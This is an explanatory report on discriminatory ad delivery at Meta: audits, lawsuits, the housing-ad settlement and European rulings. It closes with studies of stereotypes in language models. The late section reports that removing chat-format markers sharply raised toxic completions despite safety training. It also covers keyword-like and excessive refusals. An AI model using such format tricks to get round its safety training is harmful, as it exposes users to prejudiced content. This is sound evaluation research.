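The neutral ads provide the best evidence that Meta's software treated the colleges differently, because they differed only in the name, the picture of the college and the link. The gap was wider with the colleges' own ads, partly because of the faces in them. The researchers had chosen a typical ad for each college, which showed a Black person for the for-profit college and a white person for the public one, and Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that faces strongly affect who sees an ad. The third version has the same complication. Keiser has also been a non-profit university since 2011.

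These gaps are also much smaller than those between lumber and cashier ads. Nearly half of the people who saw the public college's neutral ad were Black. Equal numbers of Black and white voters were eligible to see it, so it reached Black voters at about 88 percent of the rate for white voters, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The public college's own ad reached Black voters at 74 percent of the rate for white voters, which would fail. The rule does not apply to college ads, and rivals' bids may have affected both figures, but the comparison gives a rough idea of the effect's size.

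A more serious objection is that the colleges in each pair differ in more than their finances. Black viewers may be more likely to know Strayer's name or have relatives who studied there, and therefore more likely to click on its ad. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and choosing voters at random, but they acknowledge that familiarity could matter. The college audit controls for admission requirements and location, but it does not rule out that real differences in interest affected how Meta's software delivered the ads.

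### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the city's Superior Court on 11 February 2025. It sued under the District's Human Rights Act, which bans discrimination by any business that serves the public, rather than Title VII. Imana and colleagues had described the District's law in their paper as one of the broadest of its kind.

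The Equal Rights Center made two claims, both through the District's consumer protection law. It argued that Meta denies Black users equal enjoyment of personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram by steering ads for for-profit colleges towards them and ads for public colleges towards white users. It pleaded this as both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. It also argued that Meta deceives users by saying it picks the ads most relevant to each person when it relies partly on race. The centre asked for a court order to stop the practice, damages and civil penalties.

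Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused and rejected each of Meta's arguments (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

| Meta's argument | Judge Williams's answer |
|---|---|
| The centre had not identified the consumers it was suing for. | Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District are a sufficient class. |
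| The Human Rights Act has a separate rule for ads, which covers only ads indicating that a business will refuse someone service. | The centre objects to how Meta distributes ads, not to what they say, so the general ban applies. |
| The centre had not shown intent or an unjustified disparate impact. | It had named a specific practice, the delivery software, and linked it to a racial disparity. |
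| The centre had not identified any misleading statements. | It had identified several, and the law does not require that anyone was actually misled. |
| Section 230 protects Meta from liability for other companies' ads. | The alleged harm comes from Meta's steering, not from the ads. |

The ruling on Section 230 matters most for other cases. Judge Williams followed a 2024 ruling by another judge of the same court, who held that the law protects a platform only from harms that originate in particular content posted by others. She also rejected the argument that Meta should be immune because it would have no ads to steer without advertisers. Datta and colleagues predicted in 2018 that a platform would lose its protection if its own software did the selecting.

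Meta can still reasonably reply that the steering is harmful only because of what the ads offer, since a similar gap in ads for two brands of shoe would not lead to a lawsuit. The harm therefore depends on the advertisers' content more than the ruling suggests. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court has decided the point, so a higher court could disagree with the ruling.

Judge Williams also ruled before any evidence was presented, at a stage when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. She therefore did not decide whether Meta discriminates or whether the 2024 audit is sound. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case...*, Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, reads the ruling as allowing both the intentional discrimination and disparate-impact claims to proceed. That reading is fair because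 neither claim was dismissed, but the judge's answer to Meta on this point discusses only disparate impact.

The court told Meta to respond to the complaint by 14 August 2025 and both sides to propose a timetable by 2 September. The case was still open in September 2026. The plaintiff's lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, were then using their campaign page, *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, to ask for petition signatures and information about for-profit universities. No ruling on the merits or settlement has been reported.

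### Intent

The centre will need more than the audit to prove intentional discrimination. Its complaint lists ways Meta could infer a user's race, including the Facebook groups people join, their friends, and Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT college entrance exam, which registered clicks about students' ethnicity. These facts make it plausible that Meta's software could use race or a close substitute. But the software could produce the same gap without estimating race, by learning which users had clicked on Strayer's ads and finding others with similar friends and interests. An auditor who sees only the number of viewers in each region cannot tell which explanation is correct.

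Intent matters less in a disparate impact claim, which is why Imana and colleagues framed their audit that way. They argue that once a plaintiff has shown a significant disparity, the platform has to justify it. But intent still affects the remedy in the Equal Rights Center's lawsuit, which also seeks punitive damages and accuses Meta of "evil motive" or wilful disregard for users' rights. The center can cite Meta's 2023 acknowledgment that its models might wrongly predict a group's interest in some ads and so show that group too many or too few of them. That would help to show that Meta knew of the risk, though not that it wanted the result. Meta's internal records would be better evidence, and a plaintiff can demand them in a lawsuit, but an outside auditor cannot.

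Meta would probably argue that it shows people relevant ads. Brody answers with a 1950 railway segregation case, in which the Supreme Court held that low demand among Black passengers did not justify refusing one of them service, even if "on the average, persons like him are served". By this reasoning, a Black user who wants to attend a public college should not miss its ad because other Black users clicked on something else. The comparison is imperfect because the railway refused a passenger who had asked for service, while each ad space goes to one advertiser and every user misses most ads. The comparison is strongest if Meta's software relies on race or a close substitute, but the audit could not establish whether it does.

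### Harm to individuals

The audits also cannot identify anyone who missed an opportunity. If a public college's ad and a competitor's ad each reach 1,500 people, and the audiences are 46.6 and 54.0 percent Black respectively, about 110 fewer Black people see the public college's ad. Nobody outside Meta can say who missed the ad, whether they would have applied, or whether they saw another ad for the same college the next day. Imana and colleagues noted in 2021 that, without access to users' profiles, they could not test whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of seeing a job ad. They could only compare the overall make-up of two audiences.

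In its request to dismiss the case, Meta objected that the centre had not said how many Black users in the District had received the ads, or had attended a for-profit college and done worse as a result. The audit's audience was in North Carolina. Judge Williams replied that whether the centre could sue was a separate question from whether it would win.

The centre may be able to win without finding anyone who was misled or harmed, because the District's consumer law bans deceptive practices either way. The amount of any damages would be harder to settle without such a person, since the centre has asked to prove it at trial. A public college's ad is worth far more to someone who would have enrolled than to someone who would have ignored it, and the published data do not distinguish between them.

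## Legal responses to Facebook's ad delivery in the United States and Europe

The Equal Rights Center's lawsuit may eventually produce a judgment on whether Meta's ad delivery is discriminatory. The federal government charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019 and settled the case in 2022. The settlement required Meta to change how it delivers housing ads but did not establish that the company had broken the law. An outside test in 2025 found that the new system narrows racial gaps, but that advertisers pay more and reach fewer people. In Europe, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminates by sex, but they cannot force Meta to change it.

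### From the 2019 charge to the 2022 settlement

The government's case grew out of complaints about ad targeting. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued Facebook for letting advertisers discriminate against mothers, disabled people and Spanish speakers, among others. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) opened its own case that August. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that Facebook had earlier told HUD that advertisers, not the company, were responsible for targeting.

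In March 2019 Facebook settled with the civil rights groups and agreed to restrict the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. According to Fortune (2019), it also promised to apply the same restrictions to "Lookalike" audiences, which are users who resemble a company's existing employees or customers, and to let anyone search the housing ads running across the country.

HUD charged Facebook nine days after that settlement became public. HUD (2019) alleged that Facebook had let advertisers exclude people it classified as parents, as non-Christian or as born outside the United States, and draw a red line on a map around neighbourhoods they wanted to leave out. The settlement had already dealt with much of this, but HUD also objected to ad delivery. It argued that Facebook predicts responses to an ad by grouping users with similar traits and behaviour, and that these groups may match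 the ones the law protects. In HUD's view, the software then works just like an advertiser who deliberately targets or excludes a protected group. If so, a landlord who wants to reach everyone can still end up with a discriminatory ad. Facebook said it was disappointed and promised to keep working with civil rights experts, according to PBS's *Facebook faces charges of housing discrimination for targeted ads*.

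An administrative judge would normally have heard the charge, but Facebook chose a federal court instead. That gave the Justice Department 30 days to sue. The two sides agreed to pause the deadline and negotiated for three years. The department filed its complaint and the settlement on 21 June 2022, and Judge John Koeltl approved the settlement within a week.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes three practices that the complaint challenged. According to the complaint, Meta let advertisers choose housing audiences by protected traits, used such traits to find users who resembled an advertiser's customers, and ran delivery software that relied partly on race, national origin and sex to decide who in the chosen audience saw a housing ad. The department alleged both disparate impact and disparate treatment,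 the legal term for intentional discrimination. It argued that Meta discriminated intentionally by designing software that relied on protected traits, whether or not anyone at the company wished to exclude a group.

No court ruled on those arguments. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to change its ad system and pay a civil penalty of $115,054. The changes mattered more than the penalty, which was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for Meta.

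In response to the 2019 settlement, Facebook replaced Lookalike audiences for housing ads with a modified tool called Special Ad Audience. Imana and colleagues cite a later audit which found that the new tool's audiences were still demographically biased. In 2022, Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of the year.

The terms on ad delivery were more unusual because they required Meta to adopt a system that did not yet exist. Meta had until December 2022 to build it and agree with the Justice Department on how much the system must reduce skew. If they did not agree, the settlement would lapse and the government could take Meta to court. After a short extension, they reached agreement on 9 January 2023.

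### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta calls the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares two figures for each ad. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ad showings, from any advertiser, that the ad's eligible audience received over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the showings of that particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two:

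**variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

A 40/60 split between men and women against an even baseline therefore gives a variance of 0.1, or 10 percent.

The measured variance depends on the baseline. Suppose the eligible audience has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but over the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 200. Men then account for 300,000 of the 500,000 showings, so the eligible ratios are 0.6 and 0.4. An ad shown equally to men and women has a variance of 10 percent, and the system would try to shift showings towards men. Meta and the government had a practical reason to weight people by the number of ads they saw, since Meta has few chances to show an ad to someone who rarely opens the app. But people may open the app less, or see fewer ads when they do, for reasons unrelated to their interest in a flat.

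The system takes users' sex from their profiles and does not count ads shown to people whose gender Meta does not know. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code, using a standard statistical method. It then measures variance across four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

After an ad starts running, Meta repeatedly measures its variance and multiplies the bid in its auction formula by an extra factor to reduce it. For example, a housing ad with a quality score of zero might be worth 1.5 cents in the auction for a certain woman's attention and lose to a rival worth 1.6 cents. If women have received too few of the ad's showings so far, the system might multiply the bid by 1.1, which makes the ad worth 1.65 cents, so it wins. When a group has received too many showings, the system can lower the bid instead.

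A machine-learning model trained on past ads chooses the direction of each adjustment by predicting whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the variance. The model uses the latest measurement of the ad's variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. Meta does not give the model an individual's race or gender. Meta also adds random noise to the counts of showings by group, to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.

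Meta began using the system for housing ads in January 2023. Corpus and Koenecke date it to 2024, but the U.S. Department of Justice's letter to the judge (2023) gives 9 January 2023 as the start date, and *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023), from the property news service Inman, reports that Meta launched it that week. Meta also said it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover.

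### Targets and checking

The settlement sets coverage targets for the percentage of housing ads that must have a variance below 10 percent and below 5 percent, so not every ad has to meet these limits. The targets rose in stages during 2023.

| Measure | Ads with over 1,000 showings, April 2023 | Ads with over 1,000 showings, December 2023 | All ads with at least 300 showings, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
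| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

A variance of 10 percent still allows large gaps. In the example above, men were shown the ad at two-thirds of the rate for women, which would fail the four-fifths rule that regulators have used in hiring. A variance of 5 percent gives a ratio of 82 percent and would just pass.

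The threshold is even looser for small groups. Suppose the eligible ratio is 15 percent for Black users and 60 percent for white users, and an ad gives them 5 and 70 percent of its showings, with every other group's share matching its eligible ratio. The variance is again 10 percent, so the ad meets the target, although Black users received only a third of the showings their eligible ratio implies. The variance is the share of showings that would have to move between groups to match the baseline, and a small group can lose most of its showings while the variance stays low.

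Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the figures as the independent reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta tells Guidehouse how many times each housing ad was shown to each group, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the firm had issued five reports by the end of 2024.

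Those reports can reveal errors in Meta's calculations but not in its data. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse does not run test ads and has no access to Meta's internal systems. Meta has also not told Guidehouse how much random noise the figures contain, so if Guidehouse ran its own ads and got different results, Meta could attribute the difference to the noise.

### Testing the system from outside

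Imana and colleagues published the first independent test of the system in 2025. Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing, so they ran each ad twice and declared only one copy as a housing ad. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta may reject those that are not declared. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two public universities, insurance and financial services, several of which they expected Meta to deliver unevenly.

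Each ad ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. The two copies targeted separate lists so that they would not bid against each other. The copies may therefore have faced slightly different competition, so the researchers ran each test on three sets of lists. Testing six ads for two characteristics (race and sex) three times each produced 36 pairs.

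The system clearly worked for race by its own measure. It reduced the variance from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. The variance for sex was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 ads without the system, so there was less to correct.

Only Meta knows the eligible ratios needed to calculate these figures, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with the system. This gave 42 percent Black and 58 percent white users. The method is partly circular, because ads will tend to look close to a target calculated from their own results. But separate data from Meta support the estimate. Its rough counts of how many people on an uploaded list it matched to accounts came to 43 percent Black and 57 percent white.

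On average, an ad with the system reached 9.82 percent fewer people than its twin, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02 percent more. The second result follows from the first, since reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11 percent. The drop in reach is unsurprising, because raising a bid wins auctions that the ad would otherwise have lost, which uses up the budget faster, and lowering a bid gives up showings that would have been good value.

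Ordinary delivery of the hair-product ad favoured Black women. The system reduced the number of women and of Black users who saw it, as intended, but in four of six comparisons the other group's audience shrank too. In a fifth, one group's audience fell substantially and the other's did not rise to match. Researchers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by taking an opportunity away from one group without giving it to another. With only six comparisons of a single ad, for a product that offers little opportunity, the result is better evidence that levelling down can happen than of how often it does. Imana and colleagues later corrected an error in their published figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.

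The system also had a much weaker effect on ads that the researchers labelled as job or credit ads. They ran the hair-product ad under each label to three audiences:

| Label on the ad | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Against a baseline of 42 percent, the job and credit versions had variances of roughly 13 to 18 percent, well above the threshold for housing. Meta had extended the system to these fields voluntarily and has published no targets for them. It may have allowed more variance there or adjusted bids less strongly. The test used one ad that was not about jobs or credit, so results for real job ads may differ. Still, employers have little reason to assume that the system gives job ads the same protection as housing ads.

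### Meeting the targets without widening access

Imana and colleagues also examined the settlement's terms and found several ways Meta could comply without giving more people a chance to see an ad.

The variance is based on how many times an ad is shown rather than how many people see it, so Meta could meet a target by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. Something like this is plausible because Lambrecht and Tucker found that women who saw their science-careers ad tended to see it more often than men did.

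The coverage targets count an ad with 1,000 showings the same as one with a million, so Meta could meet them on small campaigns and leave the largest ones skewed. The researchers estimated the possible effect using Meta's public data on about 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion showings in total. The racial target allows 19 percent of ads to miss the 10 percent threshold. If those were the largest 19 percent, they would account for 1.03 billion showings, or 79 percent of the total, compared with about 250 million for a random 19 percent. The target also allows 39 percent of ads to miss the 5 percent threshold, and the largest 39 percent would account for 90 percent of showings.

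No evidence suggests that Meta has done this, and the Justice Department says the system operates on all housing ads. The calculation also assumes that spending on housing ads is as concentrated as spending on political ads. But Guidehouse only has to confirm the percentages, so its reports would not show whether most of the ads that miss the threshold are large. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would close this gap with little downside.

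The system adjusts only for sex and estimated race, but the Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and families with children. The system also treats sex and race separately. Suppose the eligible audience is a quarter each Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and an ad goes only to Black men and white women in equal numbers. Half the viewers are women and half are Black, so both variances are zero, although no Black woman has seen the ad. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide published by the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) lists this gap among the system's failings and argues that platforms should ask users which housing and job ads they want to see instead of predicting it.

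The government negotiated the settlement before anyone had built such a system. The settlement still made Meta reduce a gap that outsiders could measure, which none of the earlier changes to targeting had done. The targets were a poor proxy for wider access to housing, but the government could have tightened them only with Meta's consent or through the trial that both sides wanted to avoid.

### Splitting the budget

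The higher cost might have been acceptable if correcting skew always made ads more expensive. Imana and colleagues tested whether it did by trying a simpler method. They divided the $20 budget equally among four campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system.

Across 36 comparisons, the split budget nearly always reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. But the result suggests that much of the extra cost comes from how Meta designed its system, and that a better design could narrow the gap between groups without shrinking the audience.

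A housing advertiser could not split its own budget between separate campaigns by race or sex, because Meta does not let housing advertisers target by either. Lambrecht and Tucker ran into the same obstacle when Facebook rejected their separate campaigns for men and women. Meta could split the budget for the advertiser using the race estimates it already makes, and it already offers tools that divide a budget among campaigns automatically. Advertisers would also find a split budget much easier to understand than a hidden multiplier on each bid.

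Advertisers of public services have more freedom. Corpus and Koenecke tried the method with the state agency whose Google ads for new businesses had gone disproportionately to men. Women owned 39 percent of American businesses in 2023, and the agency did not want its advertising to widen that gap.

Separate campaigns for men and women would miss users to whom Google assigns no gender, often because they are not logged in. Advertisers can target users Google has labelled male or female but have no direct way to target the rest. Corpus and Koenecke point out that people without a label are more likely to be non-binary or to have left few traces online, which is associated with low income. A public agency therefore has good reason not to exclude them.

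The researchers designed a version of the split that included users of unknown gender and ran it in January and February 2025. It reduced the skew towards men. Because it included users of unknown gender, it cost less than targeting every user by gender, though more than ignoring gender. The researchers could measure the gender balance only with Google's own labels, however, and outside audits disagree about how accurate such labels are.

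The agency's approach also let it define a fair audience for itself, as an even split in line with the state's population. Meta's system always compares an ad's viewers with the people who have recently been seeing ads on Meta. A city could not use it to make its housing ads reach Spanish speakers in proportion to their share of the population.

### After the settlement's term

Court oversight of Meta's ad delivery was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither the Justice Department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension or a replacement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, showed no filing after January 2023, so neither side had asked the judge to settle a dispute in nearly three years.

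Meta's duties under the agreement applied only during the agreement's term. Unless the parties extended the agreement without publicity, Meta no longer has to run the system on housing ads, meet the coverage targets or submit figures to a reviewer. It may have kept the system anyway, since it had already chosen to use it in other fields.

The public record since June concerns ad targeting. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded on 9 July that Meta still required American advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads and accept fewer targeting options. Meta's help page on these ads barely changed between late June and the start of August. Meta had widened the credit category in January 2025 to include other financial products and services, according to its guidance for developers. None of this shows whether Meta still adjusts delivery, but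 researchers could find out by repeating the 2025 test. If Meta had switched the system off, an ad with the housing label would no longer be delivered very differently from an identical ad without it.

The Fair Housing Act still applies, so HUD, the Justice Department or a private group could bring a new case over later ads. They would have to argue the main legal question again, because the settlement did not establish that delivery software can violate the act. The settlement also never bound other platforms.

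### Job ads in Britain

The American settlements did not protect users in Europe. In 2021 Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, tested how Facebook delivered job ads in Britain. It posted ads for real vacancies, let Facebook's software choose the audience and recorded who saw the ads.

| Job advertised | People who saw the ad |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |
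| Pilot | 75% men |
| Psychologist | 77% women |

Global Witness's test was simpler than the paired audits in the United States and did not try to separate the effects of prediction from those of price or qualifications. But the higher price of showing ads to women cannot explain why two of the four ads went mostly to women. The most likely explanation is that Facebook's software predicted who would respond to each job. The pattern closely matches the one Ali and colleagues found with lumber and cashier ads. The choice of jobs is another weakness, because mechanics and nursery nurses are among the occupations most segregated by gender. The pilot and psychologist ads suggest that the skew is milder, though still large, in other work.

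Global Witness had become interested in the subject after looking at Facebook's own recruitment. In 2019 only 3 percent of the people who saw an ad for jobs at Facebook were 55 or older, although nearly 20 percent of its British users were in that age group.

Global Witness also submitted job ads that deliberately excluded women or people over 55. Facebook asked the group to confirm that it was complying with the rules on discrimination, then approved the ads. The group withdrew them before anyone could see them. At that time Facebook blocked such targeting only in the United States and Canada.

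Global Witness took both findings to two British regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection. Schona Jolly, the lawyer who wrote the submission to the equality commission, argued that the facts raised a strong suspicion that Facebook was violating the Equality Act. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that it was considering extending its limits on targeting to more countries. Those limits would not have affected the mechanic ad, because Global Witness had not excluded anyone.

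### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness later ran similar tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France. It and local women's organisations took the results to the Dutch and French equality bodies, which both found against Meta.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex when it showed job ads to Facebook users in the country. It held that Meta's ad delivery software reinforced gender stereotypes, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it to prevent this. Meta was therefore responsible even though the employer had asked for a mixed audience. The ruling went further than the American settlement, in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

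On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treats users differently according to their sex and that this amounts to indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make the system non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

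Neither decision is binding. The Dutch institute issues opinions, which courts take into account but need not follow, and the French authority can recommend changes but not order them. The women's organisations would have to go to court for an order or damages. In the United States, by contrast, a federal judge could enforce Meta's obligations, although no one had ruled that the company had discriminated.

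Meta could defend itself in a European court, because the law allows a practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Meta could argue that showing people relevant ads is a legitimate aim, since employers pay for ads to get applicants. It would have difficulty showing that its current system is necessary. It has been running a system in the United States that delivers housing ads more evenly, and the budget-splitting tests suggest that a cheaper alternative exists. However, the American system did far less to even out the delivery of ads labelled as job ads, and Meta would need to build a version for countries where it has never had to measure skew.

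## How these tests were carried over to language models

While equality bodies were examining Facebook's job ads, researchers applied two of these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. In the completion test, researchers give a model half a question about a social group and record how it finishes the question, as Baker and Potts did with Google in 2013. In the name test, they change only the name on a document, much as Sweeney changed the names in her searches. Citations connect the completion test to the 2013 study, although one link relies on a later author's statement. The name test came mostly from experiments with fictitious résumés, which are older than any of the search and advertising cases.

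### Stereotypes collected from search engines

To measure stereotypes in a language model, researchers need a list of them. Early lists came from paid participants, who could write down only the stereotypes they knew. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, the 2021 study by Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, took its list from search suggestions instead.

The researchers combined 382 groups with five openings, such as "why are [group] so" and "what makes [group] so", and entered the resulting queries into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. They then removed by hand any suggestions that were ungrammatical, neutral or about passing trends such as a video game. This left about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups, a third of them about professions.

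They looked for these stereotypes in five kinds of language model, including Google's BERT and a version of it trained on about a hundred languages. These models predate chatbots and work by filling in a hidden word. For an unfinished question such as "why are parents so", the model gives every word it knows a probability, and the researchers kept the 200 likeliest. Some words are likely after any group, so they re-ranked the 200 by how typical each was of the group in question:

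**typicality = log (probability of the word with the group named ÷ probability of the word with the group hidden)**

Suppose a model gives "strict" a probability of 4 percent after "why are parents so", and 0.5 percent when the word "parents" is also hidden. The ratio is 8, and its logarithm is about 2.1. If "bad" has probabilities of 6 and 5 percent, the ratio is 1.2 and the logarithm about 0.2. "Bad" is more likely after the full phrase, but "strict" ranks higher because the word "parents" raises its probability much more. In one of the study's examples, this correction replaced "math", "money" and "children" with "alcohol", "technology" and "dates" among a model's top four answers for what old people are bad with.

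Choenni and colleagues then counted how many of the collected stereotypes appeared near the top of each model's ranking. Every model reproduced some of them, and most were best at reproducing stereotypes about countries. The multilingual models were worse at reproducing those about age, gender and politics. The researchers suggest that these models may be weaker in any one language, or that stereotypes from different cultures may partly cancel out.

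A low score on this test does not mean that a model is free of stereotypes, because the list contains only what search engines allowed to appear. The engines had shown no stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, so the test could not count them. Yet when the researchers looked at the models' own top words, one model's words for homosexuals included "dirty", "filthy" and "gross". Google's filter had hidden such words from its users, which also kept them off the list that researchers used to test other systems.

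The study also tested how easily these associations change. The researchers briefly trained the models further, a step called fine-tuning, on 4,354 articles from one of five news outlets. About 1,000 articles were enough to shift some associations. After training on the New Yorker, one model's words for police officers included "cold" and "deadly", and after Fox News they included "polite" and "loyal". Choenni and colleagues warn that they picked out a few interesting examples, which do not support firm conclusions about the outlets. The result is still relevant to the defence that such systems only mirror the public, since whoever chooses the training text also chooses which part of the public the model reflects. The text was not the only influence, because larger and smaller versions of the same model, trained on the same data, showed little or no agreement in the emotions they attached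 to different groups.

Leidinger and Rogers describe this study as inspired by Baker and Potts. The study does not cite Baker and Potts, and it credits its technique to earlier work on which pronouns a language model prefers. Leidinger was well placed to know, having written a 2023 paper with two of the study's three authors, but the study by itself shows only a resemblance to Baker and Potts's 2013 work.

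### Twelve openings and seven chat models

In their 2024 study, Leidinger and Rogers combined the twelve question openings from Baker and Potts's 2013 study with the 171 groups from their own audit of search engines a year earlier. This gave just over 2,000 unfinished questions. They put each one to seven chat models that anyone could download, all of them small by the standards of the time.

Developers train chat models to hold a conversation and often to refuse harmful requests. Leidinger and Rogers let each model write a continuation of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". They used other software to label the remaining answers as toxic or not and to rate how favourably they described the group. They then repeated the test with a short safety instruction before the question, which told the model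 to avoid harmful or prejudiced content.

| Model | Refusals without safety instruction | Refusals with it | Toxic answers without safety instruction | Toxic answers with it | Toxic answers without instruction or chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 72% | 99% | 1 | 2 | 136 |
| Mistral | 62% | 45% | 6 | 3 | 148 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40% | 27% | 1 | 8 | 106 |
| Zephyr | 18% | 16% | 6 | 7 | 146 |
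| Sailor | 8% | 9% | 12 | 60 | 148 |
| Starling | 7% | 24% | 0 | 1 | 155 |
| Falcon | 0% | 0% | 162 | 222 | 90 |

Models did not need to refuse often to give harmless answers. Without the safety instruction, Llama-2 refused 72 percent of the questions and Starling only 7 percent, but together they gave only one toxic answer. Starling also described the groups most favourably. This weakens the case for blocking whole subjects, as Google does by showing no suggestions, because a system can complete a question about a group without insulting it.

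Without the safety instruction, Llama-2 and Starling refused less often, as one would expect, but Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr refused more often. Sailor and Falcon gave fewer toxic answers without it. The other five models each gave fewer than ten toxic answers with or without it.

The format of the question mattered far more. A chat model normally receives each message inside special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. When Leidinger and Rogers left out the markers, the models treated the question as text to continue, much as autocomplete does. In six of the seven models, toxic answers rose from between 0 and 12 to more than 100. Putting the safety instruction back increased them further in five of those six. Safety training had apparently taught these models how to behave in a conversation but left many of the underlying associations in place.

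Falcon's developers had not trained it with such markers, so leaving them out should have changed nothing, but its toxic answers fell from 162 to 90. The two runs probably differed in some other way, which is a reason to treat all these counts as approximate.

Some refusals looked like the result of keyword filtering. Several models consistently refused questions containing "gay" but seldom refused those about bisexual, pansexual or queer people. Falcon sometimes produced a stereotype and a refusal in the same response, ending a question about Black women with "are so angry" and then adding an apology.

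Different groups fared worst in the chat models than in search. Google heavily filtered suggestions about ethnicity and sexual orientation, but questions about ethnic groups drew 75 toxic answers from the chat models, the most of any category, compared with 17 for gender and 14 for sexual orientation. The list has 49 ethnic groups and 10 defined by sexual orientation, so the number of toxic answers per group was about the same for both. Falcon gave most of the toxic answers, so the ranking reflects that model more than chat models in general.

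### The completion test in other languages

In *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024) asked Baidu's search engine, Baidu's chatbot Ernie and Alibaba's chatbot Qwen the same questions about 240 groups in Chinese society, and used software to label the tone of the answers. On average, 36 percent of Baidu's search suggestions about a group were negative, compared with 33 percent of Qwen's completions and 11 percent of Ernie's. The search engine and Ernie differed by 25 percentage points even though Baidu makes both. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to discard 72 percent of Baidu's search suggestions for changing the question or dropping the group.

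Just over a quarter of each chatbot's completions also appeared among Baidu's suggestions. Liu and colleagues treat these shared answers as stereotypes because they assume that search suggestions reflect what people believe. They checked 100 of them by hand and judged all to be stereotypes, though some were mild, such as "polite" for people of Japanese descent.

Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues (2025) ran a Japanese version in *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts*, combining 301 groups with twelve templates, some of which asked outright for something bad about the group. A model developed in Japan refused 0.3 percent of the requests, compared with 12.2 percent for an English-based model and 29.3 percent for a Chinese-based model. The Japanese model also gave more toxic and negative answers than the other two, so its low refusal rate was not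 simply the result of harmless replies.

The table in which Nakanishi and colleagues summarise earlier work leaves out the 2013 study. It begins with the study by Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, which they describe as the start of this kind of direct testing.

The models in all these studies are now old. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, by asking for short stories in ten languages, each about a character with one fixed trait, such as a religion or an income level. They recorded the other traits the model gave the character, and counted an association if a trait appeared at least twice as often as usual and the difference was statistically significant. A panel of 247 people in Britain then rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

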